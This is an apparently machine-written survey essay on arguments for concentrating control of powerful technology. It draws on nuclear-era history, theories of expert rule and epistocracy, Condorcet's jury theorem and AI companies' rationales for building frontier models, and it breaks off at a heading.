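# Elite stewardship, national greatness, sovereign power and safety as arguments for concentrating control of advanced technology

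## What it means to concentrate control of a technology, and how the arguments for it are built

Control of a technology is concentrated when one or a few parties, called holders, decide who may build, have or use it. A handful of governments have held nuclear weapons this way since 1945, and in 2026 companies, officials and writers are arguing about whether the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI, should be controlled by equally few parties. Supporters of concentration have different reasons. Some would give control to experts, or to a company that considers itself cautious. Others want to make a nation great, believe that no private party may rival the state, or see danger in letting many people have something that can kill on a large scale.

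### The bomb in 1945 and an AI model in 2026

On 3 October 1945, almost two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Harry Truman asked Congress for a law on atomic energy (Truman Library, 1945). He proposed an Atomic Energy Commission whose members the President would appoint with the Senate's consent. The commission would take over the government's plants, stockpiles and ore-bearing land, and could buy or condemn more. It would be illegal to produce, use, import or export materials for atomic energy except on the commission's terms. The commission would also write the security rules for information. Congress created the commission the following year.

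On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released a model called Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, a closely related model with fewer safeguards, only to partners it had already vetted (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the government's concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls at the end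 of June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### Four questions inside the word "control"

Control of a technology involves four separate questions: who may build it, who may have access to it, who decides on its use, and who gets the benefits. The answers differed for Fable 5 that month. The company had built it, the government shut it down, and investors stood to profit from it.

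Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that the opposite slogan is similarly ambiguous. A company that promises to "democratise" AI may mean that more people will use it, help develop it, share in its profits or have a say in its governance. These goals can conflict, since a public with a real say may choose to restrict access. Governance, as they use the term, includes decisions about development and profits as well as use.

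Papers on the atomic bomb from the 1940s treated control over its use, production, custody and commercial benefits separately. In Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the United States and Britain promised not to use the weapon against third parties without each other's consent and not to pass on information except by mutual agreement. A separate clause let the American President set the terms for Britain's share of the commercial benefits. Britain therefore had a veto over use but almost no claim on profits. Truman's 1945 plan kept tight control over production but sought to spread the benefits. He wanted the commission to license its property only on condition that peacetime products were widely distributed, on terms that would prevent monopoly. In a statement published by the Truman Library (1948), he defended civilian custody of the weapons themselves, while the President held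 responsibility for their use.

For frontier AI the answers are less settled, and different parties give them. Anthropic still decides when to build. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. Access in June depended first on the company and then on the Commerce Department. Use had already been disputed earlier in the year, when, Bove recounts, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare and the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". As for benefits, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale.

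The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to find new toxins. A few licensed researchers might use it in a closed setting while the medicines go to anyone who needs them, so access would be narrow but the benefits wide. Similarly, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes that governments hold small, non-voting stakes in AI companies through a public fund, which would give citizens part of the gains without giving officials power over what the models do.

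### Who might hold it, and what market share has to do with it

Control of a technology can be held by anyone from one person to the whole world. In 1944 two men, Roosevelt and Churchill, agreed in a note, since published by the U.S. State Department, that the bomb should stay secret and "might perhaps, after mature consideration," be used against Japan. The holder can also be a body of experts, a company, a group of companies following common rules, a state, a pair of allied states as in the Quebec Agreement, or, at the widest, an international body. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has proposed an international consortium that would run the world's only project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile account, treats that proposal as a power grab. It is right that an international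 body would still hold control. Moving control to a world body changes who decides, and if only one project may exist, control is more concentrated than it was when several companies competed.

Political control of a technology is the power to decide what other people may build, have or do, whether through law or because nobody else has the technology. It differs from market share, which lets a company raise prices and squeeze suppliers. Fable 5 had a very large number of users (Anthropic spoke of hundreds of millions), yet in one evening a government that sold no models took away the maker's power to serve them.

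The two can overlap, though. Sharma and Monalisa argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that AI companies have power partly because armies and public agencies have come to depend on their computing, cloud systems and software. If a government cannot do its work without a supplier, the supplier's terms of service begin to matter as laws do. How far that has already happened is an empirical question that counting customers cannot answer.

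### Three premises

The arguments for concentration come from quite different political traditions, but most of them fit one form:

1. The technology is exceptionally powerful or dangerous.
2. This holder is fit to control it.
3. No less concentrated arrangement would do as well.

Therefore this holder should control it.

Adam Thierer complains in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings the same call for central management, whether in the name of safety, security, jobs or the sharing of wealth. The observation is fair, but it does not refute those calls. An argument can be wrong about radio and right about plutonium, depending on whether its premises hold for each technology.

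Truman's message follows this form and shows where it tends to be weak. He said plainly that atomic force "in ignorant or evil hands" could bring disaster on the nation and the world. He addressed fitness by offering a commission answerable to the President and Congress, along with the faith of the American people that they would use the knowledge for human welfare. To support the claim that no milder measure would be enough, he said only that society could not protect itself without prompt action. That is a reason to act, but it doesn't rule out milder measures such as private plants under strict inspection, which he did not discuss.

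The comparison in the last premise deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because there are nearly always options between a free-for-all and a single holder. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with required technical testing of frontier models. Such an agency could keep a dangerous product off the market without the state building or owning it. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) makes a similar argument against nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or operating control, and proposes that the state act as referee instead of main player. Anyone who argues for a single holder has to show that these arrangements would fail, and has to compare them with how a single holder would really behave, including the mistakes it would make.

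### Why an argument can work for one holder and not another

The danger of a technology does not by itself determine who should control it. If frontier AI is as dangerous as a weapon, that is a reason to keep it from reckless people, but it equally supports every candidate who can claim to be careful. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and concludes that it cannot be left with oligarchs. Amodei also thinks the risks are grave and is uneasy about private companies building the technology, but *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he prefers joint governance to control by the government alone. Miotti also starts from the danger but proposes an international consortium. They disagree only about who is fit to control the technology and what the alternatives are.

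The case for concentrating control also depends on where the control would apply. Truman used the same facts about the atomic bomb to support a single holder within the United States and an agreement among several nations abroad. He argued for tight national control inside the country, where the government could enforce it. But he did not expect an American monopoly to last, because scientists agreed almost unanimously, he wrote, that the essential theory was already widely known and that foreign researchers could catch up in time. He therefore proposed talks with Britain and Canada, and then with other nations, to head off an arms race, but kept the manufacturing processes out of those talks.

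The argument may also justify only one kind of control. If the government was right about the jailbreak in June 2026, that would support limiting access until someone fixed the flaw. It would not entitle the government to decide which models Anthropic builds next or to take a share of the revenue. People who establish a narrow point about access often speak as if they had also justified these other kinds of control.

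### Legitimacy, competence and accountability

Even if all three premises are true, a reader may doubt the conclusion. A party that would do the best job does not obviously have the right to decide for everyone else, and "fit to control" can mean several things.

Legitimacy is the right to rule, which is different from the ability to rule or the tendency to rule well. Anthropic's protest in June was mostly about legitimacy. The company said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, and that this order met none of those conditions. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, and it obeyed the order, but its complaint would make sense even if the order had been wise. Seger and colleagues use the word a little differently, to mean that people accept the process as fair and well considered.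 Acceptance is easier to measure than a right, but people sometimes accept rulers who have no right to rule them.

Competence is the ability to do the job. In 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers and others it approved case by case. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. Within a week, somebody had leaked them on a public file-sharing network. Meta was entitled to restrict its own model but could not enforce the restriction.

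Accountability is the ability of those affected to learn what a holder does, to object, and to sanction or remove it. In 1954 members of the House of Commons pressed Churchill about who had known of his 1943 agreement with Roosevelt. According to Hansard (1954), he said he had addressed his telegram to the Deputy Prime Minister and the War Cabinet, but that it might have "slipped out at some point" because of the secrecy around the project. Herbert Morrison, who had sat in Churchill's wartime cabinet, replied that the War Cabinet had never learned of the agreement, and that the Cabinet Office had confirmed this to him. British voters had removed Churchill in 1945, but without knowing that the agreement existed. When a holder is beyond all such checks, others are subject to its will even if it is kind. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this condition domination.

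A holder that claims stewardship says it controls a technology on behalf of others and will serve their interests. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy in 1945, regarded the atomic bomb as the property of the American people, which officials could not give away without public approval. On that view, the government was a steward and the public was the owner. In polls cited in a history of the period by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, some 70 percent of the public objected to sharing atomic secrets with other nations. Nobody asked the people of those nations. A steward can be sincere and popular with the people it claims to serve but still have no authority from the others its decisions affect.

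### The five arguments

The five arguments fill in the common form in different ways, and each is exposed to a different kind of evidence.

| Argument | Holder | Main premise | Finding that would count most against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rule (Robert Dahl's "guardianship") | A minority with special knowledge and virtue | Most people cannot judge the dangers well enough to decide | Experts decide no better than informed citizens, above all on questions of value |
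| Private stewardship | A company that trusts its own caution | Somebody will build the technology, so the careful should be in front | The company's caution gives way when rivals or investors press it |
| National greatness | A nation, acting through its government and chosen firms | A nation's power, rank and shared achievement are goods worth pursuing, and the technology secures them | The lead brings little of lasting value to the nation, or wide diffusion brings more |
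| Sovereign power | The state | No private party may hold power that rivals final public authority | Laws, testing and courts keep the state's authority intact without ownership or direct control |
| Safety | As few holders as possible, perhaps a single project | More holders mean more chances of disaster, or a race that makes all of them careless | Concentration fails to lower the total risk, because the technology leaks or the holder is itself the larger danger |

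In practice people mix these arguments. Truman appealed to danger, but he also wanted to maintain American "pre-eminence in science and industry", which is an argument from national greatness. In June 2026 the government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 because of a possible jailbreak. When it relented, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. A jailbreak is a reason to repair a model's safeguards, whoever its users are, but demanding that the model suit one country's interests requires a separate argument from national greatness or sovereignty.

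## The argument that those who know best should rule

For a dangerous technology, the argument for expert rule, or guardianship as the political scientist Robert Dahl called it, has four steps:

1. Good decisions about the technology require knowledge that few people have.
2. Some people have that knowledge and would use it for the public good.
3. The rest of society can identify those people.
4. Therefore those people should decide.

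Suppose a government has to decide whether to let the public download an AI model that can help design viruses. Someone has to judge how much the model adds to what a trained biologist could find elsewhere, and how hard the laboratory work would still be. Few voters could answer either question, but a virologist could at least begin to.

To reach its conclusion, the argument needs a premise linking what people know to who has the right to decide. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen includes one in his statement of the argument in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012): political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and if that is so, the people who know should rule. Critics have attacked each part of the argument, and defenders have revised it several times in response.

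### From Plato to the nuclear "priesthood"

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned navigation, and they call the one man who studies the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato concluded that cities' troubles would not end until philosophers ruled or rulers took up philosophy. He thought philosophers could learn what is good, so they would know where the ship should go as well as how to steer it. To keep his guardians honest, he denied them private property, and he let them take the highest offices only at fifty, after decades of study and testing. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture condensing his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) found the same idea in Confucius and in Lenin's doctrine of a party that knows the laws of history. He wrote that brutal and incompetent regimes have often used the idea as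 an excuse, but that this does not refute it, since democratic ideas would also fail if judged by the regimes that have invoked them.

H. G. Wells tried to make guardianship open to anyone who would accept its discipline. The world state in his novel *A Modern Utopia* (1905) is run by an order called the samurai. Any healthy, intelligent adult over twenty-five may volunteer after meeting an educational standard, and membership is not hereditary. Members give up alcohol, tobacco and trading for profit, and spend a week alone in the wild each year. In return they hold nearly all the responsible posts, including those of judges, doctors and legislators. Wells relied on the hardship of this discipline to keep out people who wanted power for its own sake, but an ambitious person could endure it to gain power.

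The technocracy movement wanted engineers to run the American economy. Its leader, Howard Scott, drew on the economist Thorstein Veblen, who had argued that engineers understood industrial production and that its owners mostly obstructed it. During the worst of the Depression, in 1932 and 1933, Scott's group proposed to replace politicians and business owners with technicians, and money with certificates based on units of energy. Newspapers gave the idea enormous attention for a few months, while many people could not tell whether Scott was an expert himself. Then other engineers challenged the group's figures, reporters found that Scott did not have the engineering credentials he claimed, and most of the interest collapsed.

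Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, applied the idea to a single technology. In a 1972 article in *Science*, he described a "Faustian bargain" in which nuclear engineers offered society almost inexhaustible energy from breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they burn. In return, society would need "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to (quoted in Nuclear Green, 2010). He noted that a military "priesthood" already guarded nuclear weapons against accidental use, and he expected civilian reactors to need similar vigilance, perhaps for longer. Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Alvin Weinberg* credits him with coining both "nuclear priesthood" and "Faustian bargain".

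In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, Weinberg started from a well-known estimate of one meltdown for every 20,000 years that a reactor runs. A company with one reactor might accept those odds, but a world with 10,000 reactors would have a meltdown every two years on average, and he doubted that the industry could survive that. Better engineering would help, but he also wanted to confine American reactors to about 100 isolated sites, run by a professional "cadre" under the sort of security that nuclear plants had during the war. He admitted that this would "buy order at the expense of freedom", though only for some 200,000 people on 5,000 square miles. A year or so later, in *Beyond the Technological Fix* (1978), he likened the cadre to the professionals who have kept up the Dutch dikes for about a thousand years. He conceded that nobody can guarantee an institution will last that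 long, and recalled that Hitler had expected his Reich to.

Weinberg wanted experts to operate the technology but did not ask them to decide alone whether society should have it. He thought an energy source that a third of the public feared or rejected would not survive, even if it won referendums, and he sought terms its opponents could accept. The need for a priesthood also depends on how engineers design the machine. Nuclear Green, which is enthusiastic about molten-salt reactors, argues that this design, developed by Weinberg's own laboratory, would have removed much of the danger that the priesthood was meant to watch. Other engineers may dispute that, but designers can sometimes make a technology safer for ordinary people to handle, and anyone who proposes guardians should first ask whether that is possible.

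The political theorist Daniel A. Bell defends "political meritocracy" in *The China Model* (2015). He would keep elections for local government and choose national leaders by examination and by their record over decades in lower posts. This is a more serious answer to the problem of identifying guardians than Plato's or Wells's, because it uses evidence of how people have governed. Bell says that China falls well short of the ideal, and he worries about corruption, leaders who entrench themselves, and whether people who never chose the system will accept it. He suggests that a referendum might be needed to settle the question of acceptance, which would mean asking ordinary voters to judge the system.

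### Brennan's right to competent decisions

Jason Brennan's version is the strongest modern one, because he starts from the people who have to live with a decision. His competence principle, in *Against Democracy* (2016), is roughly that it is presumably unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through a decision made by an incompetent body, or made incompetently or in bad faith. Brennan asks the reader to imagine a defendant whose jurors ignored the evidence, or convicted him because they disliked his kind of people. The defendant has a complaint even if he is guilty. Brennan argues that voters have the same sort of power over their fellow citizens as jurors have over a defendant, and that many use it just as badly.

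This version does not depend on the claim that wise people deserve power. According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan argued in an earlier article that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, and that epistocracy, or rule by the well informed, would at least be less unjust than universal suffrage. In the book he considers several forms of epistocracy. One would give extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge, much as John Stuart Mill wanted to do for the educated. In another, a council of people who had passed such a test could veto laws but not make them. Such a council could stop the release of a dangerous technology without gaining any power to use it, which makes it one of the milder kinds of guardianship.

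The competence principle applies to guardians too. If a board of experts decides in haste, or its members have a financial stake in the decision, the people affected can make the same complaint as the defendant. The board would also have to be competent to make the whole decision. Toxicologists, for example, are not trained to judge how many deaths would justify withholding a useful chemical. Somebody also has to write the test of competence, so the public still needs a way to judge those who set it.

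### Values, risks and virtue

In a 1953 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), Dahl wrote that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". He returned to the subject in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). By the time he wrote a more general critique of guardianship in *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989), he had decided that rule by guardians would be worse than democracy.

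Dahl's first objection is that technical knowledge does not settle questions of value. Nuclear planners had to decide whether a country may threaten an act that would be monstrous to carry out, which targets it may hit, whether it should retaliate once deterrence has failed, and when it should surrender. Facts matter to each of these decisions. In a 1962 West German war game, for example, between 10 and 15 million simulated deaths occurred even though the players had aimed only at military targets. But knowing that figure still leaves planners to decide whether any purpose could justify it. Dahl saw no reason to think that weapons experts were better at such judgments than other people, and he suspected that their work might dull their moral sense. Yet in the age of Einstein, according to The New Atlantis' *The Lost Prestige of Nuclear Physics*, an awed public credited nuclear physicists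 with moral wisdom as well as factual knowledge.

Plato would have replied that true guardians know both what is good and how to achieve it. Dahl answered that no science combines these two kinds of knowledge. He proposed a test for any philosophers or social scientists who claimed to have such a science. They would set out their policies in a dozen different fields, specialists in each field would examine the results, and everyone else would judge how the claimants did.

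Risk creates a related difficulty, because even an expert who could estimate every probability perfectly would have no expert answer to which risk to take. Dahl imagined two strategies. One offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war for ever, but if war comes it kills almost all Americans. The other makes war more likely but would kill about a quarter of them. If, for illustration, the first strategy carries a 10% chance of war and the second a 40% chance, the expected loss is about the same under both, about a tenth of the population. Many people would still choose the second because the country would survive a war, and others would choose the first because there would probably be no war.

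Experts are also not obviously more consistent than other people about risk. Dahl described an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first. When the researchers described the same programmes in different words, most people switched, and sophisticated respondents did so as often as naive ones.

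Dahl also doubted that specialists understood matters outside their specialty. He gave the example of American planners who put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same, which made arms control harder, and by the 1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads. Many critics had used common sense to predict the Soviet response. Dahl added that as late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. These embarrassing failures do not show that voters would have done better, since nobody consulted them and some of the critics who were right were also specialists.

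The guardians must also be good, and Dahl wrote that no regime had worked out how to recognise, recruit and train virtuous rulers, or how to remove those who proved unsatisfactory. Willingness to put the public first is harder to check in advance than an engineer's competence, which can be judged from past work, because an ambitious candidate for power has every reason to look public-spirited. In *Democracy and Its Critics*, Dahl therefore put the burden of proof on the would-be guardian, arguing that each adult should count as the best judge of his or her own interests unless there is a compelling case to the contrary.

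Supporters of expert rule often point out, correctly, that democracies rely on experts all the time. Dahl accepted that a public can delegate a decision, as long as it knows enough to set the terms and can take the authority back. If most people don't know enough to do that, he wrote in his book, "we have alienated control over our lives to others" (quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus). He thought this had already happened with nuclear weapons. Sterre van Buuren's recent paper *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* concludes that no existing idea of what nuclear strategy requires makes weapons policy compatible enough with democracy. This fits Dahl's view that democracy copes badly with these weapons, but a supporter of guardianship could also cite it. If citizens cannot really control a technology, they may have to choose between giving it up and leaving it to experts they do not control.

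### Why being right does not make someone the boss

Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a group blog, divides the case for epistocracy into three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some citizens know those answers better than others, and their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority. The philosopher David Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy.

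In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund responds to the claim that those who know best should rule by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws, then Catholics would have a right to rule everybody else if Catholicism were true. Hardly anyone accepts that, and Estlund thinks the argument is no better when economists take the place of Catholics. The authority of doctors over patients doesn't support the argument either. Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that a doctor is allowed to operate mainly because the patient has agreed, and most people never agreed to the authority of their government.

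Estlund argues that expert rule fails because a justification for power must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view. This standard leaves out crazy and vicious objections but includes some mistaken ones. *Why Not Epistocracy?* applies it to Mill's plan to give educated citizens extra votes. Education probably does help people to govern well, but educated people may differ from everyone else in other ways that make their judgement worse. In a society where mostly rich white men go to university, their shared biases could cancel the benefit of their studies. A government could correct for this by choosing a group of educated voters that matches the population in race, class and sex, but a citizen could still suspect that the group shared some other bias that nobody had thought to measure. Estlund says this suspicion is not unreasonable given the history of privileged electorates, and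 that it defeats the proposal even if it is mistaken.

The same doubt arises about technical experts. People who choose a career in reactor engineering may have been more comfortable with radiation than their neighbours before they had any training. The training improves their judgement about reactors, but this self-selection may bias it. An AI company's safety staff would face the same suspicion, and their salaries could also bias them.

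One epistocratic reply comes from Brennan, who denies that he has committed the fallacy. He argues that incompetent people may not rule over others because they are incompetent, and this does not require him to claim that expertise gives experts a right to rule. Similarly, a court may dismiss a bad juror without showing that the remaining jurors are wise. The reply is sound but incomplete. After a society excludes some of its voters, those who remain still make rules for the people it excluded, who can fairly ask why they should obey.

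In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Thomas Mulligan argues that if reasonable objections are fatal to epistocracy, as Estlund's standard implies, they are also fatal to democracy and every other plausible system. Estlund partly concedes this. He admits that his argument does not establish equal voting, which he regards as a questionable ideal, and that defending it would require some other ground, such as fairness or equal respect. Mulligan's objection identifies a real weakness in Estlund's case against expert rule, because somebody has to decide, and a standard that excludes every possible decision-maker does not help in choosing one. Still, equal voting has one advantage over expert rule, which is that nobody has to accept that he is less fit to govern than his neighbour.

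Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-designed representative democracy is already a form of epistocracy, because it can put an especially competent subset of citizens in office. They also argue that it does this while avoiding Estlund's worry about hidden bias. Truman's proposed Atomic Energy Commission would have fitted this description, since voters could have removed politicians who chose its members badly. For a dangerous technology, this seems a better way to use experts than guardianship. But it depends on voters being able to see how the experts have performed, which they cannot do if the government keeps the work secret.

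### How well experts foresee the results

Guardians would have to foresee the results of their decisions. Dahl doubted that they could. He cited J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher who had reviewed studies from many fields and found that expertise did little to improve predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock was then starting a much larger test, which he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

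Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 probability estimates from them. The experts typically gave a probability to each of three possible futures, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock then checked whether events that an expert had called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, and whether the expert had given higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that did not.

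On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance. Simple rules that extended the recent trend beat them, and statistical models did better still. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own region than well-read experts from other fields, although both groups beat undergraduates who had seen only a short briefing. How the experts thought mattered more than their qualifications. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds did better than those who explained everything by one big theory. Experts the media often consulted tended to do worse than obscure ones.

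Expertise can still be useful despite these results. Tetlock asked about wars, elections and economies, and an engineer who judges whether a pump will fail has far more repetitions to learn from. But a decision to build or release a technology usually needs both technical judgement and political or economic forecasting. The planners who put multiple warheads on American missiles understood the missiles well enough but were wrong about what Moscow would do next.

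Experts of a certain kind did better in later tournaments. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a competition with about 500 questions on world affairs, and Tetlock entered a team of several thousand volunteers. IARPA scored the forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores were better. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the team's combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly a tenth. The top 2% of volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, mostly stayed near the top from one year to the next, which would not have happened if they had merely been lucky.

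This strengthens the case for guardianship where it had been weak, because a society can identify good forecasters by scoring their predictions. But the method did not pick out the people with the best titles or the most senior positions. Most of the questions had answers within about a year, while some of the most important decisions about a technology depend on what happens over decades. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought superforecasters and subject experts together for several months to estimate the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause it at 0.38%, and the median expert at 3%. The two groups argued at length, but their estimates hardly converged. A government that wanted to let the best judges decide would have had to choose between estimates that differed about eightfold and that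 nobody can check before the end of the century.

### One good judge against many ordinary ones

A guardian may judge better than any single citizen and still judge worse than all the citizens voting together. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

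Take a guardian who is right 80% of the time and 101 citizens who are each right only 55% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, so its chance of being right is:

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k), summed over k = 51 to 101, which is about 0.84

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. On average, about 55.5 citizens vote correctly, and the number is usually within five of that. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer vote correctly, which happens about 16% of the time. These mediocre judges, deciding by majority, are therefore right more often than the guardian by four percentage points, and about 70 of them would be enough to match the guardian's accuracy.

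That result depends on the citizens' errors being independent. Suppose that on about 15% of questions, all 101 citizens follow the same television channel, which is also right 55% of the time. On those questions they are in effect one voter. The majority's overall accuracy then falls to 80% and it loses its advantage over the guardian, even though each citizen is still right 55% of the time.

Misleading evidence can do the same damage even if nobody copies anyone else. Suppose the evidence points the right way on three-quarters of questions, and each citizen is right 65% of the time on those. On the remaining quarter it points the wrong way, and each citizen is right only 25% of the time. The average citizen is still right 55% of the time overall. In a large electorate, the majority gets nearly all of the straightforward questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it is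 right about 75% of the time, and adding more voters would not improve that.

| Who decides | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| One guardian, right 80% of the time | 80% |
| 101 independent citizens, each right 55% of the time | 84% |
| The same, but each right 51% of the time | 58% |
| The same, but each right 45% of the time | 16% |
| 101 citizens at 55% who follow one source on half of all questions | 70% |
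| 101 citizens at 55% on average, with misleading evidence on a quarter of questions | 75% |

The theorem does not prove that democracy is better than expert rule. If each citizen is right slightly less than half the time, which is possible on a technical question where the obvious answer is wrong, a majority vote is even less likely to be right than a single citizen. A defender of expert rule can also use the theorem, since five independent guardians who are each right 80% of the time would form a correct majority 94% of the time. And the theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, so it does not help anyone choose between Dahl's two nuclear strategies.

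There is reason to distrust a small group of experts who agree with each other. Five specialists who trained in the same departments and use the same computer model may be little better than one. General Lee Butler, a former commander of American strategic nuclear forces, blamed the lasting faith in nuclear weapons partly on "a priesthood who speak with great assurance and authority", in a National Press Club speech published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. A book review in Physics Today describes nuclear scientists in government who came to see themselves as a priesthood and scorned colleagues who told unwelcome truths. A group that scorns such colleagues loses members whose errors differ from those of the rest.

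Lucky (2019) argues in *Flawed Wisdom* that epistocracy may degrade the systems that produce the knowledge it needs, because expert rulers' policies also affect what researchers study. If a ruling body funds most of the research on a technology and controls who may see the data, outside scientists will tend to repeat its mistakes. Having more of these scientists review a decision will then do little good unless some of them can run their own tests.

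## The argument that careful AI companies should hold the technology first

Expert rule needs somebody to choose the experts. The founders of AI companies who claim a similar role chose themselves, by raising money and building the technology. Their argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will strongly influence how safe it is and what people do with it.
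3. We are more careful than the others who would build it.
4. Therefore the world is safer if we are among the first.

A company that argues this way only has to be more careful than whoever would otherwise lead the industry. It does not have to show that it would govern well. This standard is much lower than Plato's, but it is hard to check because nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without the company.

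### What the founders wrote

In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, drawn partly from Musk's later lawsuit, reproduces the message. Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December. Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. In 2016 Musk complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

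By 2017 OpenAI's founders were afraid of each other. They were arguing over who should run the company, and OpenAI later recounted that they had realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In September Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts that he had said he did not want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much it mattered to him. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (quoted in Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*). They also had doubts about Altman, and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them asking him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his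 political goals.

These people knew one another well and shared a cause, yet they could not agree on which of them would hold the technology safely, and outsiders have less information to judge by.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter turned the argument into policy. OpenAI said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, typically meaning a better-than-even chance of success within two years, it would stop competing and help that project. The promise fits the argument, because a company that only wants a careful developer to be first should accept a careful rival getting there before it.

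Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and were not confident that it would go well. The company has since called its position a "calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. *The Checklist*, by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, adds the practical argument that the company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology.

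In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the plan was to reduce risk across the industry through a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a careful company's methods. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was less comfortable with the position of companies like his and counted AI companies among the possible abusers of powerful AI. Quartz observed that the essay also reads as a positioning statement by the head of a company with a lot of money at stake.

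### The pivotal act

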